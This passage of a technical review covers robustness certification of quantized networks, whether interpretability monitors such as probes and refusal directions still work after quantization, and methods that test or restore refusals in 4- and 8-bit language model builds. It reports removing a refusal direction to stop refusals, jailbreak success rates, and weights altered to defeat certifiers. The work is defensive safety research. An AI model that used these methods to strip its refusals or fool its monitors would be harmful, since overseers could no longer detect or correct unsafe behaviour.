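The results aren't directly comparable because Henzinger and colleagues used a smaller 6-bit network and checked only some of the test images, which is how their certified score can exceed their accuracy. Solver timeouts also lowered their scores. Still, Lechner and colleagues checked the whole test set with a limit of 20 seconds per image. Most of the improvement came from training, since splitting the ranges reduced the share of undecided clothing images only from 19.23% to 18.51%.

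The method failed on CIFAR-10. Depending on one training setting, the network had either 83.1% accuracy and no certified images, or 30.0% accuracy with 22.4% certified against changes of four levels. Lechner and colleagues traced this to the integer format's limited range. During training, the interval endpoints reached the smallest and largest permitted values, where the gradient is zero, so the network stopped learning.

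### Theoretical and practical soundness

Integer networks have a big advantage for verification because adding integers in any order gives the same result unless a sum overflows. Floating-point sums can change with the order of addition, which is also why two inference engines can produce different outputs from the same weights and input.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that existing verifiers don't guarantee what users think they do. They call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the output of the exact, real-valued network, and practically sound if it bounds every output the deployed network can produce, whatever order the hardware performs the arithmetic operations in.

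Many verifiers account for rounding by computing with intervals and rounding both ends outwards. This gives only theoretical soundness. Suppose a verifier works with two significant digits and adds 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.02 + 1.0 from left to right. Every partial sum fits in two digits, so nothing is rounded and the verifier reports exactly 1.1. A graphics card with the same precision that starts with 1.0 loses each small number to rounding and gets 1.0. The verifier's result is therefore correct for the real-valued sum but not for the deployed one. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because it would still analyze the real-valued network instead of the deployed one.

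Szász and colleagues prove that interval methods can fail in this way whenever the hardware may add numbers in any order. They also built networks whose behavior depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and none of the ten verifier configurations they tested was sound in practice. They don't offer a sound alternative, but they point out that interval bounds cover the deployed network if its arithmetic is deterministic and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. The fixed-order kernels that developers built for reinforcement learning could make it practical to meet these conditions on more systems.

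Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another answer, because its rounding error has a known bound. An 8-bit network that uses only integer operations can therefore have a firmer guarantee than the 32-bit network it came from. This doesn't extend to every model described as quantized, since many 4-bit language models store only their weights as integers and convert them back to floating point before multiplying.

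### Certificates that allow for floating-point rounding

The other approach is to keep floating point and subtract the worst-case rounding error. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, starts from a quick check for real-valued networks. Let m be the chosen class's score minus a competitor's score, and let L be an upper bound on how fast m can change as the input changes. If m is greater than L · ε for every competitor, no input within ε of the original can change the label. With a margin of 2.0, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so the label cannot change.

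In floating point, no such L exists, because two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still round to different outputs. Murray therefore keeps the real-valued L and subtracts two more terms:

m − L · ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

Here m is the floating-point network's margin. E₁ bounds the rounding error in that margin at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε. If E₁ is 0.1 and E₂ is 0.2, the example above still passes with 0.2 to spare, but if both are 0.3, it fails. A separate check rules out overflow.

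Someone who trained the network can probably ignore this problem at 32 bits, but someone who downloaded it from a stranger can't. Murray searched for false certificates from an existing certifier whose calculations are exact. In three normally trained 32-bit networks, the search found them only at radii up to about 0.000002, and found none for real test images at the usual radii. But after Murray altered the weights to amplify rounding errors, the search found attacks on 24 certified MNIST images, 204 clothing images and 370 CIFAR-10 images, although accuracy fell by less than two points on each dataset.

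Allowing for rounding means certifying fewer inputs. Part of the loss can be recovered by also running the network at 64 bits before deployment and measuring how far the 32-bit results differ. The table gives the share of test inputs that Murray could certify, in percent:

| Data | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
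| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (letters and digits) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs are very large compared with the radius, which makes the rounding errors large compared with the margin. Network size doesn't explain the loss, since the network for letters and digits has the same hidden layers and loses only about a point. Each check takes a few milliseconds on a laptop. ERAN, an older tool that also accounts for rounding, certified at most 0.02% of images on four of the five image datasets in its own 32-bit mode.

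Murray's method certifies nothing at 16 bits, the precision at which most of the language models in earlier sections start, because its bounds are too loose. The theory also assumes that the hardware rounds every operation separately in the standard way, which excludes many fast kernels on graphics cards. A proof assistant has checked the mathematics, but not the Python program that applies it.

### When a failed attack looks like robustness

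When a network is too large to verify, testers attack it and count the inputs it still classifies correctly. The usual attack repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and changes them in the direction that raises the loss. This can fail on a network that rounds its activations or reduces each one to a single bit. The gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so the attack may never change the original image, and the network will appear robust without having been tested. Rounding only the weights doesn't cause this problem, because the output still changes continuously with the input.

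Attackers can use a substitute gradient such as the STE, but it can point the wrong way, as it can in training. Giacobbe and colleagues could measure how often a gradient attack fails because they already knew whether each image was vulnerable. They used an iterative attack that others had proposed for quantized networks. It found every vulnerable image at full precision and at 10 bits but missed 2 at 9 bits, 2 at 8 bits, 4 at 7 bits and 3 at 6 bits. The 7-bit network had 33 vulnerable images, so the attack missed about one in eight.

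These are small numbers from one small network, so the size of the effect on other networks is unknown. On a larger network, the tester has no exact answer to compare with and can't know what share of attacks was missed. An attack designed for full-precision networks would probably do worse because it doesn't account for the rounding.

Some checks on an attack are easy to run. One is to raise the radius until the attack should succeed on every image. For one of Zhang and colleagues' 6-bit networks, QVIP found that none of the 100 test images was robust to changes of up to 30 levels per pixel, so an attack that failed on any of them at that radius would have to be faulty. Another check is to attack the full-precision surrogate, where gradients are reliable, and run the resulting images through the deployed network. On images where both the real-valued and quantized versions of Giacobbe and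 colleagues' network were vulnerable, 80–94% of the attacks found on the real-valued version also worked on the quantized one.

Lechner and colleagues' verifier avoids the problem because it never treats a failed attack as evidence of safety. If the gradient steers the search in the wrong direction, the verifier splits the input range and continues, so a bad gradient slows verification but can't produce a false certificate.

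## Whether interpretability findings carry over to the quantized model

While robustness tests and proofs concern a network's outputs, interpretability researchers study the activations inside it, and some developers base safety audits on their findings. A probe is a small classifier that detects a property, such as whether a prompt is harmful, from a model's activations. A direction is a line through the space of activations along which a property varies. Researchers usually find it by subtracting the average activation on one kind of prompt from the average on another. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. People can often interpret these features.

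Researchers usually build interpretability tools on the full-precision model. After quantization, a tool may misread the activations. It may also read them correctly but show no change, even though the model now behaves differently.

### Reading a compressed model with the original's tools

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, so it would help if one trained on the original model also worked on compressed versions. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, tested this on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They compressed the models by pruning, setting half the weights in the main matrices to zero. The table shows how much of the variation in the pruned Gemma's layer 12 activations each autoencoder reproduced, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads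 and adds to.

| Activations | Original autoencoder | Original, with 25% of its own weights pruned | Retrained on the pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.802 | 0.793 | 0.859 |
| Feed-forward output | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.750 |
| Residual stream | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.883 |

Retraining helped little in the residual stream and more elsewhere. The feed-forward row is doubtful because the language model's loss without an autoencoder is 5.056 in the first column and 3.125 in the other two, though all three values should come from the same pruned model. Gupte and colleagues conclude that retraining may be unnecessary, but they did not test quantized models.

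The compression method also matters. According to *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), the official autoencoder for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the original model. Pruning half the weights raised this to 2.4% with Wanda, which takes activations into account, and to 7.7% with a method that removes the smallest weights.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each feature still responds to the same text. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, checked this by running the same text through original and rounded models and reading both with the same autoencoder. A feature survived if its activations in the two models had a correlation above 0.9:

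| Bits | Gemma-2-2B, features surviving | Gemma-2-2B, change in perplexity | Pythia-70M, features surviving | Pythia-70M, change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | +2.6% | 98.3% | +1.0% |
| 7 | 81.3% | −5.6% | 86.3% | +2.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | +4.0% | 62.4% | +14.7% |
| 5 | 27.7% | +17.7% | 38.0% | +71.2% |
| 4 | 12.4% | +46.1% | 14.5% | +371.1% |

At 6 bits, Gemma lost nearly half its features by this standard, while its perplexity barely changed. All the lost features still had correlations of at least 0.5, so rounding had degraded them without destroying them. The surviving share also depends heavily on the cutoff. For Pythia at 6 bits, it is 80% with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44% with a cutoff of 0.95.

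The 4-bit figures are probably too pessimistic for the builds people use, because Duan rounded to the nearest value with one step size for each output channel, whereas common 4-bit formats use a separate step size for every few dozen weights. The fall in perplexity at 7 bits is weak evidence that rounding improved the model, because the unrounded Gemma's perplexity was suspiciously high for a model of this size, at 459 in the main test and 46 in a second test with more context.

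Strong features are much safer to rely on than weak ones. In Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of the top quarter of features by peak activation survived, compared with 5% of the bottom quarter. Weak features contribute little to the total variation, which may explain how an autoencoder can reconstruct a compressed model's activations well even though many features have changed. Pruning and rounding damaged mostly the same features when Duan matched their effects on perplexity, so the pruning studies are probably some guide to quantization.

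A low correlation can mean that information has been lost, or only that it is encoded differently and a new tool could still find it. *ApexQuant* (2026) tests for both possibilities in image models by fitting a new probe at every level of quantization and also applying the full-precision probe unchanged. The new probe shows whether the information is still there, but a developer who wants to keep using an existing monitor needs the unchanged probe's result. Duan used unchanged autoencoders, so new ones may still be able to recover the lost features.

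### A refusal direction that outlasts the refusals

The best-studied direction is the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing it from a chat model's activations largely stops the model from refusing, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) recomputed the refusal direction in compressed versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They compared it with the original using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.990–0.996 after 8-bit or AWQ quantization, but 0.34–0.90 after pruning. Removing the new direction still switched refusals off in the compressed models, and adding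 it still switched them on.

They argue that quantized models stay safe because they keep the original refusal mechanism. But they measured attack success only for the original and pruned models, and relied on earlier work for evidence that quantized models stay safe. Their pruning results also show that the cosine predicts behavior poorly. Two pruned versions of Llama-2-7B had similar cosines, 0.351 and 0.337, but the first failed to refuse 17% of harmful requests and the second 60%. The original model failed to refuse 16%. Some of the cosines may also be low because the direction was measured in a different place, since the best layer or token position changed in most of the pruned models but in none of the quantized ones.

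Kadadekar's audit, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compares the refusal direction in quantized models with the original. The cosine between them stayed above 0.97 in all eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds, even those that had lost most of their refusals. If some of those builds were faulty, as seems likely, the high cosine is even less reassuring, because it stayed high despite the faults.

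Kadadekar also tried three other internal measurements. Changes in the uncertainty of the first token and in the model's confidence did not distinguish the dangerous builds from the others. The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was true of both safe and dangerous builds.

### Why behavior can change when the direction doesn't

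Whether a model refuses depends on how far along the direction a prompt's activations lie, and on what later layers do with them. Suppose a model refuses when a prompt's position is above 2.0, and harmful prompts average 2.4 and harmless ones 0.4. If rounding lowers every position by 0.5, the averages become 1.9 and −0.1. This equal shift cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other, so the measured direction stays the same, but the average harmful prompt no longer triggers a refusal. The cosine between the directions measured before and after rounding also ignores length, so it would stay at 1 even if the gap between the groups shrank by half. Prompts closest to the threshold are most at risk of a changed decision.

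Later layers can also move the threshold. When Masud and Shefa weakened the panda preference by rounding only the output layer, the activations in earlier layers stayed identical, so no probe on those activations could have detected the change. They also found that, under HQQ at 4 bits, the direction that training had added to the middle of the network kept up to 98% of its original strength, although the preference in the model's answers grew by about 30%.

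Measuring each prompt's position avoids some of the cosine's blind spots. Kaya did this for the 3-billion-weight models, recording how far each build's activations moved along the original's refusal direction just before the reply. A negative change should make the model comply more often. The last column repeats the measured shift towards harmful or compliant replies, in points:

| Model and setting | Version | Change in position | Shift |
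|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, continuing a reply | 4-bit | −0.80 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, continuing a reply | MXFP4 | −0.61 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, writing the whole reply | 4-bit | −1.42 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, writing the whole reply | 4-bit | +0.13 | −10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, writing the whole reply | Double-size error | −0.33 | −17.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, continuing a reply | 4-bit | +0.11 | 0.0 |

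In the two 4-bit builds that changed their behavior, the activations moved in the expected direction, and mirroring the rounding errors moved them the other way. But Qwen2.5-3B's activations moved furthest in the setting where its behavior didn't significantly change. Llama-3.2-3B refused most often with the double-size error, even though that error had moved its activations towards compliance. Across all the real and altered builds, the rank correlation between activation position and compliance was −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B (p = 0.10) and −0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B (p = 0.047). The relationship may be real, but it is too weak for a developer to use to determine whether a particular build has lost refusals.

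### Measuring danger recognition before the reply

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader test that compares models, or versions of one model, without generating replies. The test uses the Jacobian lens, a recent method that estimates how a small change in a middle layer affects the final layer, averaged over many texts. The lens uses this estimate to convert a layer's activations into a ranked list of words the model could be preparing to use.

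The test reads these lists at the end of the prompt, just before the reply would begin. It counts how many of the top 100 entries in each layer belong to a fixed list of words about refusal, risk and illegality, and adds up the counts. It then compares 313 harmful prompts with 320 harmless ones that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The score is the probability that a random harmful prompt has a higher count than a random harmless one, so 0.5 means no separation. A separate StrongREJECT grader measured the share of harmful replies:

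| Model | Score, 16 bits | Score, 4 bits | Harmful replies, 16 bits | Harmful replies, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B with added safety training | 0.976 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B with refusals removed | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |

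At 8 bits, no score changed by more than 0.011. At 4 bits, Qwen3-1.7B became worse at separating the two kinds of prompt, but its rate of harmful replies didn't rise. The model without refusals partly regained the separation, perhaps because rounding made the edit that had removed it less precise.

A second score uses words associated with complying. In the three ordinary Qwen models, it rose by 0.04–0.05 at 4 bits because these words became relatively more common on harmful prompts. Harmful replies did not become more common in any model at 4 bits, so the behavioral results don't support Prosvirnin and colleagues' claim that this rise is the main vulnerability of quantized models. The compliance words also appear in polite refusals. Gemma refused 95.8% of harmful prompts at 16 bits and still had a high compliance score on them. The scores could give early warning of a weakness that other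 prompts would expose, but the study doesn't test this. With 313 prompts and 10% churn, it could also have missed a rise in harmful replies of less than about five percentage points.

Similar scores can accompany very different behavior even without quantization. Qwen3-4B and the version with added safety training score almost the same, but the safety-trained version gives harmful replies seven times as often. Some of that difference may come from how replies are graded, because plain refusals get the lowest scores and this version tends to offer a safe alternative instead.

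None of the language models in these studies has more than about nine billion weights, and most of the evidence is correlational, except for experiments that change the activations or weights directly. Such experiments by Chhabra and Khalili show that the refusal direction still controls whether a model refuses after compression. Finding out whether quantization itself has changed the model's refusals requires a separate test of the quantized model's replies.

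### Continuous prompts and their nearest text

An explanation can also fail when it describes a relaxed object by its nearest discrete counterpart. A language model converts each token of a prompt into a vector of numbers, its embedding. Developers can adapt a frozen model to a task by placing a continuous prompt, a sequence of vectors trained with gradient descent, before the input. These vectors don't have to match the embedding of any real token, so a continuous prompt is a relaxation of text. To interpret one, people often replace each vector with the token whose embedding has the highest dot product with that vector.

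In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed that the resulting text can be almost anything. They trained prompts for GPT-2 Large on five classification tasks, adding a penalty for distance from a target text unrelated to the task. The 62 targets were instructions for other tasks and random sentences. On four of the five tasks, the nearest text overlapped with the target by at least 94% on average, and accuracy fell by no more than 2% compared with unrestricted prompts. For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. On the fifth task, sorting questions by the type of answer they need, the overlap was 86% and accuracy fell by 2.3%.

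This is possible because many different prompts have the same nearest text. Suppose two tokens have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). The vectors (5, 4.9) and (5, −5) both have their highest dot product with the first token, so both translate to that token, but they are very different inputs to the network. Describing a relaxed logic gate by its largest weight is the same mistake, as with the unit that behaved like OR although its largest weight was on "A".

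Longer prompts and larger models made it easier to match an unrelated text. With only four tokens, Khashabi and colleagues couldn't get the overlap above 60% without losing accuracy. They also started each search at the target text, so the experiment shows that misleading prompts exist but doesn't measure how often they arise by accident. But prompts trained without the penalty also tend to have irrelevant nearest text. A developer who checks a stranger's continuous prompt by reading its nearest text could therefore approve one that makes the model do something else.

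## Training, repairing and testing at the precision that will be deployed

A 4-bit build can stop refusing requests that the original model refused, without any sign in its quality scores or internal activations, so a developer has to test its replies. The simplest way to make the build more likely to pass is to use more bits, and the most thorough is to finish training in the format that users will run.

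### Keeping 8 bits where memory allows

In Kaya's 8-bit format, each weight takes 8.5 bits including its share of the scales, compared with 4.5 bits in the 4-bit format. A model with eight billion weights therefore needs about 8.5 GB instead of 4.5 GB. The conversion needs no training or additional data. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds shifted significantly. Their average log-probability per token on the original's harmless replies changed by at most 0.002, compared with 0.038–0.144 for the 4-bit builds.

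*Q-resafe* reports a much worse result for 8 bits. Its attack varied how Llama-2-7B-Chat sampled its tokens. In one setting, the attack succeeded on 25.1% of harmful requests at 16 bits, 39.1% with 8-bit AWQ and 42.4% with 4-bit AWQ. If rounding had caused the rise at 4 bits, the rise at 8 bits should have been far smaller, because an 8-bit grid has steps about a sixteenth as wide and Kaya found that shifts grew roughly in proportion to the rounding error. Something else that the two quantized builds share, such as a change of software, may explain much of the rise.

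Eight bits is still the best default for the weights. The attention cache needs to be considered separately because storing it in a coarse 8-bit format removed 30.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals.

### Including behavior in the rounding objective

Most PTQ methods minimise reconstruction error, the difference between the original model's outputs and the quantized build's. This error has no sign, so it doesn't indicate whether a change made refusal more or less likely. Suppose a chat model starts a refusal with probability 0.8 on some prompt, and two candidate builds do so with probabilities 0.7 and 0.9. Their squared errors are equal, but only the first build has become less safe.

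Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, add a second reference point, the base model from which the developer made the chat model. The base model has had no safety training. With KL for the KL divergence, their loss is:

L = KL(chat ‖ build) − α · KL(base ‖ build)

The first term pulls the build towards the chat model, using the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most likely. The second pushes the build away from the base model, using the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models differ most. The weight α is 0.75. If the base model in the example refuses with probability 0.2, and the only options are to refuse or comply, the losses are:

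| Build | Probability of refusing | Squared error | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.01 | −0.37 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.01 | −0.98 |
| Exact copy of the chat model | 0.8 | 0 | −0.62 |

The loss separates A from B, but it also ranks B above an exact copy of the chat model. Wee and colleagues state that an exact copy gives the lowest loss when α is 1 and the loss covers every token. The example contradicts this, because under those conditions B scores −1.32 and the copy scores −0.83. The loss therefore rewards a build for moving further from the base model than the chat model did, which could make the build refuse too much.

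The method limits this risk by training rotations and scalings instead of the original weights. These cancel out at full precision, like AWQ's doubling of a weight and halving of its input, so they affect the outputs only through rounding errors. The choice of tokens also matters. With α at 1, perplexity was 8.43 when the loss was limited to 500 tokens chosen based on differences, but 69,031 when it covered the whole vocabulary.

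The fairest test changes only the objective and keeps the rest of the method the same. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with both weights and activations at 4 bits:

| Objective | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | SafetyBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (16-bit original) | 7.23 | 68.25 | 62.6 |
| Squared error | 8.37 | 62.21 | 57.2 |
| KL divergence from the chat model | 8.28 | 62.33 | 58.0 |
| The same, most likely tokens only | 8.29 | 62.78 | 57.5 |
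| Contrastive loss | 8.41 | 62.73 | 60.1 |

The gain may be smaller in practice. With α at 0.5 instead of 0.75, the SafetyBench score was only 58.1%, and Wee and colleagues seem to have chosen α using the same benchmark. On Qwen2-7B, the contrastive loss beat the best existing method by only 0.3 points. SafetyBench is also a multiple-choice test, and Kharinaev and colleagues found that such a test can fail to detect that a model has stopped refusing. However, Wee and colleagues also found fewer successful attacks on Qwen2-7B, which is more direct evidence.

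The method takes 26 minutes on one graphics card for a 7-billion-weight model, compared with 22 for the method it extends. The developer needs the base model's weights as well as the chat model's. The calibration text is 128 samples from Wikipedia, so the loss never measures a refusal and can preserve refusals only indirectly. The experiments stop at models with 13 billion weights and don't cover weight-only formats, which most laptop builds use.

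### Repairing a build after rounding

*Q-resafe* starts from a model that has already been quantized. The developer sends the same prompts to the original model and the quantized one, and marks the original's replies as preferred and the quantized model's as rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the quantized model to make the preferred replies more likely relative to the rejected ones. The training changes a low-rank adapter, and the method rounds the adapter's contribution to the quantized model's format.

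To limit side effects, the method updates only some weights. It scores each one by the size of the weight times its gradient, which estimates how much the loss on a reply would change if the weight were zero. A weight of 0.20 with a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.10, while a weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 2 scores 0.04. By default the method updates the top 60%, and it repeats the ranking every 1,000 updates. These are the results for a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat, using ordinary conversations as the prompts:

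| Weights updated | Successful attacks | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| All | 1.6% | 2.1 |

The repair clearly works on this test, but selecting which weights to update mainly saves time. Updating every weight was slightly safer and took less than an hour longer. Ordinary DPO on another 4-bit build also reached 1.5%, in 9.6 GPU hours. Most of the improvement seems to come from the preference data, and the selected 60% is hard to call a small safety-critical part of the model.

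Much of the repaired damage probably came from fine-tuning. The 42.2% before repair is almost the same as the 42.3% for a build made with QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantized model. The QLoRA build was nearly as vulnerable at 8 bits (41.7%), which suggests that adapter training did more harm than rounding.

For AWQ builds, which involve no fine-tuning, *Q-resafe* instead keeps the high-scoring weights at 16 bits. Attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat then succeeded 18.4–30.6% of the time, depending on the sampling setting, compared with 30.3–42.4% for plain 4-bit AWQ and 18.2–29.8% for the original model. The paper also gives a rate of 0.3% for the original, but that comes from ordinary sampling and isn't comparable with the 42.4%. If this version also selects 60% of the weights, the build averages 11.2 bits per weight, which makes it larger than an 8-bit build.

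The experiments cover two older models with about seven billion weights each. They measure only attacks and general helpfulness, so a developer who uses the method should also check that the repaired build doesn't refuse harmless requests.

### Restoring refusals lost in fine-tuning

Many companies fine-tune a chat model for their own task and then quantize it. The fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals, especially if harmful examples have slipped into the data. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the quantization step to restore those refusals.

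The method first trains a linear probe for each layer of the original chat model to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. This takes about ten minutes on an ordinary processor for a model with seven billion weights. The method then trains the quantizer's scales and clipping limits on both kinds of prompt. For harmless prompts, it keeps each layer's output close to that of the fine-tuned model. For harmful prompts, it minimises log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the probe's score and a positive score means "harmful". A score of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss and a score of −1 adds 1.31, so training pushes the activations of harmful prompts back to the side of the probe's boundary where the original model had them.

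Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on general instructions mixed with different shares of harmful examples. PTST, the strongest competing method on average, adds a safety prompt only when the model is in use. These are the harmful scores, where lower is better:

| Harmful examples in the data | Fine-tuned model | PTST | Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.07 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 5% | 40.38 | 11.53 | 7.88 |
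| 10% | 44.23 | 15.00 | 8.65 |
| 20% | 50.96 | 19.61 | 10.97 |

With 10% harmful examples, accuracy on MMLU fell from 48.30% to 47.77%. On Gemma 2 9B, the harmful score fell from 67.11 to 4.02, and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. The procedure took about 40 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

These builds have 8-bit weights and activations, so the results don't show that the method would work at 4 bits. The comparison models stayed at full precision, so the results don't include an ordinary 8-bit build of the fine-tuned model. Rounding to 8 bits is unlikely to lower a harmful score from 44 to 9 by itself, but testing that build would have been an easy check. The same probes also aren't a good way to monitor the deployed model, because training has pushed its activations towards making those probes give the desired answers.

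### Finishing training in the deployed format

If the last stage of training uses the rounded weights, the developer can test the same weights users will download. Song and colleagues' survey and the QAT experiments in earlier sections suggest this also helps quality most at very low bit widths. This approach requires the most resources, and usually only the original developer has the data and compute for it.

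The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open models that OpenAI post-trained with their expert weights in MXFP4, a format that uses 4.25 bits per weight. Post-training comes after a model has learned to predict text, and it is also when OpenAI taught these models to refuse. The expert weights make up more than 90% of each model. The larger model has 116.8 billion weights, which would take about 234 GB at 16 bits each, but its file is 60.8 GiB.

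OpenAI tested both models on disallowed requests, jailbreaks and conflicting instructions. On the jailbreak tests, gpt-oss-20b avoided unsafe output 96–98% of the time, depending on the category. OpenAI describes the results as the models' "default performance". That probably means it tested the released 4-bit weights, but OpenAI doesn't specify a number format in its account of the safety tests.

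Kimi is more explicit about K2 Thinking's 4-bit benchmark results, but these don't show that anyone tested refusals at 4 bits. Kimi also reports that generation is about twice as fast. Artificial Analysis (2025) lists the model at about 594 GB, down from just over 1 TB for its 8-bit predecessor.

Moonshot AI's 2026 model, *Kimi K3*, extends the approach to activations. Its model card lists 2.8 trillion weights in MXFP4 and activations in MXFP8, an 8-bit format, with QAT. According to NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, QAT began with supervised fine-tuning, the first part of post-training. NVIDIA lists the testing method as "Undisclosed". Google's quality claims for the QAT versions of Gemma 4 are not evidence about refusals either. Developers could add a sentence to each model card naming the file and number format used in the safety tests, which would show whether they tested the deployed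 version.

Even QAT can leave a small gap between training and deployment. Song and colleagues explain that training usually imitates low precision with floating-point arithmetic, and that a chip's running totals can overflow even when the imitation is accurate. For example, two 8-bit numbers can have a product of 127 × 127 = 16,129, and the sum of three such products exceeds 32,767, the largest value a signed 16-bit total can hold. Weight-only formats that multiply in floating point avoid this problem. The final safety test should still run on the hardware and engine that users will have.

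### When someone else quantizes the model again

A developer's tests cover the file it releases, but other companies often convert that file to suit their own chips. NVIDIA converted Kimi K3's expert weights from MXFP4 to its own 4-bit format, NVFP4, and rounded the attention weights to 8 bits, without calibration data. AMD's *Kimi K3 Quark MXFP4 AttnFP8* keeps the expert weights in MXFP4 but rounds activations to 4 bits, although QAT had prepared the model for 8-bit activations.

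Converting between two 4-bit formats can change the weights. The integer format in K2 Thinking has evenly spaced values, including every whole step from 0 to 7. MXFP4's positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 times a scale. With a scale of two steps, these become 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12 steps, so a weight at 5 or 7 must move by a whole step. MXFP4 scales must also be powers of two, which will usually move other weights as well.

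*Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4* is a conversion of this kind, from an official 4-bit release to MXFP4 with simple rounding. It scores 89.05% on MMLU, compared with 89.62% for the official version. The test compared the probabilities of fixed answers without the chat format, so it didn't measure refusals. Red Hat (2026) tested its NVFP4 build of the same model on instruction following, reasoning, function calling and coding. On its page for an MXFP4 build of Kimi K2.5, Intel tells developers to test for safety before they deploy an application. The original developer's safety tests don't cover a converted build, and the company that converted it may leave safety testing to its users.

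Some conversions leave the weights unchanged. The page for *kimi k3 nvfp4* describes one with the original 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, and argues that its accuracy should be at least as good as in the native format. That is plausible, but Wenshøj and colleagues' 3-bit ResNet-18 lost most of its accuracy when run at a higher weight precision than QAT had trained it for. More precise activations are probably less risky, and a direct comparison would be easy to run. Anyone who changes the weights, activation format or cache format should test the result as a new build.

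### A release checklist for one 4-bit build

Suppose a company has tested an eight-billion-weight chat model at 16 bits and wants to release a 4-bit build for laptops. Before testing the 4-bit build, it records the exact file, inference engine, chat format, cache precision and sampling settings. It also writes down the limits that would block release, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results. It then runs the original, an 8-bit build and the 4-bit build in the same engine and gives all the replies to the same judge.

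The limits below are judgement calls, and a company whose model could do more harm should tighten them. "Could exceed" means the upper end of the 90% interval for the paired shift is above the limit.

| Test | Prompts | Result that blocks release |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity and ordinary benchmarks | Standard sets | Much worse than other 4-bit builds of similar models |
| Direct harmful requests, one reply each | 2,000 | The rise in harmful replies could exceed 2 points |
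| Jailbreak prompts, five sampled replies each | 1,000 | The rise in prompts with at least one harmful reply could exceed 5 points |
| Harmless requests with alarming wording | 500 | The rise in refusals could exceed 5 points |
| The most dangerous requests, with people reading every reply | 300 | Any reply that gives real help |
| Other promised properties, such as unlearning | The original's tests | The build misses the limit set for the original |

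The first test detects broken builds with little computation. Kaya's failed GPTQ build lost 9.3 in log-probability per token, compared with 0.14 for an ordinary 4-bit build of the same model. The numbers of prompts for the next three tests are based on assumed churn of 5%, 20% and 10%, which gives 90% intervals of about ±0.8, ±2.3 and ±2.3 points. A build that behaves like the original will therefore usually pass. If the build gives no real help with any of the 300 most dangerous requests, the true rate at which it helps with requests of that kind is probably below 1%.

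If users can write the start of the model's reply, the company should also test the model with replies started for it. When given the first two tokens of a compliant reply, Kaya's 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B shifted by 6.8 points towards harmful replies. Replies should also run to their natural end, since Kaya's human labels differed from the judge's on 27.9% of cut-off replies, compared with 12.9% of complete ones. People should check the pairs in which the judge gave the two replies different labels, and a random sample of the rest.

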